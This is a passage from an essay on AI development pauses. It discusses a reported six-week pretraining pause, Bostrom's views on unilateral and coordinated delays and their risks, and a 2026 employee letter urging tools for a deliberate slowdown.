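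Competition limits how long any one company can wait. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading company uses up its own lead. Such a pause needs no new regulator, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. But it can hardly last the nine or ten years that a 20 percent risk could justify.

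A longer delay would need several companies, and probably several countries, to slow down together. Bostrom warns that such an agreement could drive development into secret or military programmes, or let computing power build up during the pause and cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The models of optimal delay assume someone can choose the launch date, but the signatories say the world does not yet have the means to do so.
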